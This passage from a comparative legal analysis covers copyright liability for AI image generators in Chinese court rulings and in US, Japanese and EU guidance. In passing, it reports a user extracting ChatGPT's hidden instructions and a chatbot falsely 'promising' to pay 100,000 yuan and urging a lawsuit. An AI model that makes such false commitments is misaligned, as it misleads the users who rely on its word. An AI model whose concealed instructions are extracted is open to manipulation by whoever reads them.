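SCLA appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, partly over 18 pictures and models that only loosely resembled Ultraman. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected the appeal on December 30, 2024, holding that unfair competition law should not punish the same conduct twice. It also treated the safeguards Shuimu had added after being sued as a sign that its business was not designed to gain an unfair advantage, although they had counted against Shuimu on another claim. Tab had also benefited from a late safeguard in Guangzhou, where its filter helped to reduce damages.

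### Why one company infringed directly and the other did not

The most convincing explanation for the difference between the rulings is who supplied Ultraman's design. Tab's users typed a name, and the system supplied the eyes, the crystal and the stripes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, attribute the finding of direct liability to the fact that the system generated the pictures autonomously in response to users' prompts. In the Hangzhou case, users found the pictures of Ultraman, trained the add-on on them and chose to publish it.

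The claims also differed. The Guangzhou court decided who had reproduced and adapted the design, while the Hangzhou court decided who had put infringing material online. A platform's users can be responsible for putting an image online even if the platform's software generates the whole image. If SCLA had relied on the reproduction right in Hangzhou, the court would have faced a harder question about users who uploaded nothing and only typed a prompt using someone else's add-on.

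Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe a consensus among Chinese courts that a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. This fits the Hangzhou case well but not the Guangzhou case, where users uploaded nothing. Midjourney looks much more like Tab, the platform in the Guangzhou case, because Midjourney's own model supplies Elsa's design.

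### A user pays in Shanghai

In November 2025, Shanghai's Jinshan District People's Court held a user liable and cleared the platform. The user had trained a LoRA model on images of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published the model, which let other people generate images of her. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). That is more than either company paid in the Ultraman cases.

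The case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* explains that the user acted for commercial purposes. The user copied Medusa's design while extracting the images and throughout the training, publication and use of the add-on, and posted albums and short videos online. The court found that this infringed the rights of reproduction and online dissemination.

The court found no fault because the platform had warned its users, set up complaint and review procedures, promptly removed the infringing models, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices. The decision follows the Hangzhou approach and shows that a platform can pass the test. Li and colleagues note that the full judgment is not public, so it is unclear which precaution mattered most or how prominently the platform had displayed Medusa.

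| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the character's design | Another company's model | Pictures uploaded by users | Pictures uploaded by a user |
| Rights infringed | Reproduction and adaptation | Online dissemination | Reproduction and online dissemination |
| Company's liability | Direct | For assisting users | None |
| Company's precautions | A late, incomplete filter | Blocking and review only after the lawsuit | Warnings, complaints, removal and screening |
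| Award | 10,000 yuan from the company | 30,000 yuan from the company | 50,000 yuan from the user |

The Shanghai court's reasoning on adaptation differed from the Guangzhou court's. It held that the user had not adapted Medusa because they had contributed too little creativity for the generated pictures to count as new works. By that standard, a picture generated from a two-word request for a long-haired Ultraman would not be an adaptation either. An owner could still claim infringement by reproduction if the picture kept enough of the design, so the difference matters most for pictures that change a character heavily.

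The courts also appear to differ on training. CMS reports that the Hangzhou court favoured a lenient standard for training and a stricter one for outputs, and calls the case China's first ruling that AI training is fair use. The Shanghai court, however, treated copying during training as part of the user's infringement. This may be because a general model learns from many works to draw new things, whereas the user trained the Medusa add-on to reproduce one character.

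### How far other courts will follow

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the same fault-based approach to text in a case about a chatbot that gave a user the wrong address for a university campus. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* recounts that the chatbot "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing. The user sued and lost, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the company had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about mistakes.

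None of these rulings binds other Chinese courts the way an American appeals court's decision binds lower courts. The Supreme People's Court can give a case more influence by naming it a "typical case", which National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) loosely compares to marking it as a precedent, but the case it chose in May 2025 concerned an AI-generated voice. In April 2026 the court published 45 legal issues from the previous year's intellectual property cases, translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* (2026). Six concern copyright, and none of those involves generative AI. A court in another city could therefore decide that a company like Tab only assists its users.

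## Official guidance in the United States, Japan and the European Union

Most of the lawsuits remain undecided, but official bodies in the United States, Japan and the European Union have published guidance on AI outputs. The US Copyright Office and a Japanese expert committee each explained how existing copyright law applies, and the EU has a voluntary code of practice for AI developers. None of these documents binds a court deciding whether a generated picture infringes copyright.

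### The US Copyright Office on outputs and weights

The U.S. Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) is mainly about training, and less than one of its 108 pages deals directly with outputs. The Office notes that users have obtained near-exact copies of film stills and images of protected characters from AI systems. It thinks such outputs "likely infringe" the reproduction right, and also the adaptation right if they adapt the original.

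The U.S. Copyright Office has not yet said who would be liable for an infringing output. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) said that a later part would cover training and the "allocation of any liability", but Part 3 postponed liability to another part. Disney can therefore cite the Office on whether a picture of Elsa infringes, but not on whether Midjourney or the user made it.

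When researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion, it produced a picture almost identical to a portrait in its training data. The prompt contained only a name, so the portrait must have come from the model's weights. The US Copyright Office, too, compares weights to a JPEG. It sees a "strong argument" that anyone who copies the weights also copies the portrait, even if they had no part in training the model.

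This reasoning supports the artists' claim against DeviantArt in *Andersen*, but only for works whose protected expression the model has kept in substantial part.

Characters complicate the question. In a footnote, the Office cites the law professor Matthew Sag's "Snoopy problem", which is that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. The Office accepts that memorisation may be more common if reproducing recognisable characters counts as memorisation, but it does not work out whether a model that can draw Elsa in new scenes contains a copy of her.

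### How guardrails affect fair use

The guardrails that the Office describes include filters and hidden instructions to the model. A user reportedly extracted instructions for ChatGPT to replace a copyrighted character with a different one and to refuse to imitate artists whose latest work was made after 1912.

The Office believes that effective guardrails can strengthen a company's argument that training was fair use. They matter first in assessing the purpose of the use. The Office finds it hard to see a transformative purpose in further training an image model on a popular animated series so that it can generate the series' characters. A general image generator has many other uses, and the less able it is to produce those characters, the less it resembles that example.

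Guardrails also affect how much of the copied material reaches the public. Google scanned entire books for its search engine, but a search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page long, and one page in ten was never shown. A federal appeals court ruled that this was fair use. The Office thinks that copying whole works for training may be easier to justify if the model's outputs have similarly effective limits.

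This argument can help defend the training, but it doesn't excuse a picture that gets past the filter. If Midjourney blocked 99 of every 100 attempts to generate Elsa, it would have a stronger defense of its training, but Disney could still sue over the one picture that got through. Midjourney's admission that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works seems damaging under the Office's approach. That approach is harder to apply to models that people download and run without filters.

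### An unfinished report and its critics

The Office released Part 3 on May 9, 2025 as a "pre-publication version". Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* calls this highly unusual and notes that the government dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, less than 24 hours later. Perlmutter sued, and on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that lets her stay in office during the case.

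The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) thinks the decision could lead to the report's final version, which had not appeared when the firm wrote. The U.S. Copyright Office says on its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* web page that it will publish it without substantive changes. Even a final report would not bind judges, though it could persuade them.

The report's most disputed part is "market dilution". The Office argues that a flood of AI-generated works can harm the market for the works a model trained on, even if no output is substantially similar to any of them. It would also count harm from imitations of an artist's style. Lowenstein Sandler objects that these ideas are not in the Copyright Act and that controlling fair use decisions have not clearly adopted them. The two California judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 disagreed about dilution.

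The theory would have an odd result for Rutkowski, the fantasy painter in *Andersen*. A generated castle in his style would not infringe his copyright, but sales he lost to such pictures could help show that training on his paintings was not fair use. The Office's best defense of this result is that the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting it to harm from substantially similar copies.

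Others doubt the Office's neutrality. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Joe Mullin made this criticism while opposing a bill to have the president appoint the Office's head. The House had passed the bill, which Mullin thought would make the Office more political.

### Japan's test of similarity and reliance

Japan has no general fair use defence, but article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits much AI training. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the exception covers commercial use and does not let copyright owners opt out. It applies to uses such as data analysis, where the purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression, so it does not cover generating a picture of Elsa for someone to look at.

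Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, asked a committee of experts to clarify the law. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* explains that the government did not want to wait for court decisions to accumulate. The committee included judges, lawyers and scholars (Copyright Agency, *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*, 2024), and its draft drew nearly 25,000 public comments (Privacy World, 2024). The committee published the *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, which is not legally binding, on March 15, 2024. The Agency for Cultural Affairs added a practical checklist that July, and Chambers still treats the *General Understanding* as the agency's position in 2026.

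Under Japanese law, a picture infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and its maker relied on that work. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, explain that courts should judge similarity for an AI-generated picture as they would for one made by a person. The two pictures must share creative expression, not just an idea.

Reliance means using the earlier work instead of arriving at the same result independently. In 1978 Japan's Supreme Court rejected a claim over the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo" because its composer had not known the earlier tune. With an image generator, the user may never have seen a work that the model was trained on. The committee distinguished three situations:

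1. **The user knew the work.** The user relied on it, for example by typing its title or uploading a copy.
2. **The user did not know the work, but the model trained on it.** A court would normally presume reliance.
3. **The user did not know the work, and the model did not train on it.** Any similarity is a coincidence, so there is no infringement.

A person who has never seen *Frozen*, types "ice queen" and gets Elsa is in the second situation. That user could avoid liability by showing that technical measures kept the expression in the training works out of the outputs. This will rarely help, because the dispute arises only after the generator has produced a picture similar to Elsa.

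The user's ignorance matters more to the remedy. A court can order an innocent user to stop publishing the picture, but can award damages only if the user was at fault. An innocent user might still have to pay something like a licence fee, on the principle that nobody should profit from another person's work without a legal reason.

### When the company is responsible in Japan

The committee started from the position that the user is normally the infringer. But Japanese courts sometimes treat a business as the infringer even when its customers operate the equipment. In 1988 Japan's Supreme Court held that a bar's owners counted as performing the songs their customers sang to a karaoke machine. In 2011 it treated a television recording service as the copier because the service managed the equipment and fed the broadcasts into it. An American court had reached the opposite result on similar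 technology in *Cablevision*.

The committee applied this approach to AI. A developer or provider is more likely to be responsible if its system frequently produces infringing images, or if the company knows this is likely and does nothing. It is less likely to be responsible if it has taken effective precautions, or if its system rarely infringes and a user deliberately got it to produce the copy.

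The committee also thought that a trained model is normally not a copy of its training works, but that it might be if it produces pictures similar to them with high probability. The copyright owner might then be able to have the model destroyed. The Munich court required less in its ruling on song lyrics, where some probability that the model would reproduce the lyrics was enough.

The committee did not define "frequently". Disney could probably meet most thresholds for Elsa, but an illustrator whose drawing appears once in 10,000 attempts probably could not. The user who published that one picture might still be liable.

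The presumption of reliance is also hard on users, who usually cannot inspect the training data. In its checklist, the Agency suggests searching for similar images before publishing an output and keeping a record of the prompts. This is sensible, but an image search may well miss an obscure drawing.

Article 30-4 is a source of conflict between AI developers and creators, according to WIPR, an intellectual property magazine. AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, explains that the exception does not cover training on one creator's works in order to generate that creator's "creative expressions". Because anyone may imitate a style, a developer that collected Rutkowski's paintings could argue that it wanted only his style. A court would then have to decide whether the developer also meant to reproduce parts of the paintings that copyright protects.

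### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission's guidelines treat large text-to-image models as general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. Peukert and Castets-Renard led the working group that produced its copyright chapter, published on July 10, 2025.

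A developer that signs the chapter promises to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent its model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in its terms. If the model is open source, a warning in the documentation is enough to meet the second promise. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls the ban on infringing uses a "fairly slim measure". Signatories must also give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

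The promises apply even when another company builds the final service. In a case like the one in Guangzhou, where a website passed prompts to someone else's model, the model's developer could not leave all the precautions to the website.

An earlier draft, quoted by Slaughter and May, included a requirement to limit memorisation that "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version has no measure aimed at memorisation in the model. A developer can therefore arguably keep its promise by using a good output filter, even if a memorised picture remains in the weights. If a German court then applied the Munich reasoning to images, the developer could still be liable for storing the picture.

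Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or Stability AI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

Morgan Lewis (2025) explained, when the code was still a draft, that regulators might look favourably on signatories but that following the code would not in itself amount to complying with the Act. Nor does following it amount to complying with copyright law, so Disney could still sue a signatory with excellent filters. Disney could not sue a company merely for breaking the code, but it could complain to the company and alert the EU's AI Office.

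The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and will be able to enforce them on older models from August 2, 2027, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements* reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, quickly objected that the code placed a disproportionate burden on developers. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' groups complained that the code and related measures did not protect their rights effectively. Both sides have reason to worry about the phrase "appropriate and proportionate", because the code sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards.

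### Elsa under the three documents

The table applies the documents to the running example. Where the US report is silent, it gives the general American rule.

| Question | United States | Japan | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types "Elsa" | The picture probably infringes | The picture is similar and the user relied on Elsa | The developer should have safeguards |
| The user types "ice queen" and does not know Elsa | Not knowing is no defence | A court presumes reliance, but damages require fault | The same safeguards apply |
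| Who is liable? | The Office postponed the question | Usually the user, sometimes the company | Left to national copyright law |
| What does a good filter achieve? | It helps defend the training as fair use | It makes the company less likely to be the infringer | It helps show compliance with the AI Act |

The documents differ most clearly on the legal effect of output filters. Suppose a provider's filter blocks nearly all pictures of Elsa, but one gets through and the user puts it on a T-shirt. In Japan, the filter could be a good reason to hold only the user liable. In the United States, it would help the provider defend its training more than it would help against a claim over the T-shirt. In the European Union, a developer could have kept its promise under the code and still face a copyright claim.

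A user who keeps a generated picture on a phone may be safest in Japan, where copying for private use at home is generally lawful. An American user would have to rely on fair use. The Japanese exception protects the person who makes the copy for personal enjoyment, so if a court decided that the provider had made the picture, the provider could not easily rely on its customer's private purpose.

All three documents concern copyright, so they offer little help with trademark questions, such as whether a logo reproduced in a generated image infringes. A developer could follow the EU code's copyright chapter carefully and still release a model that puts Getty's name on the images it generates.
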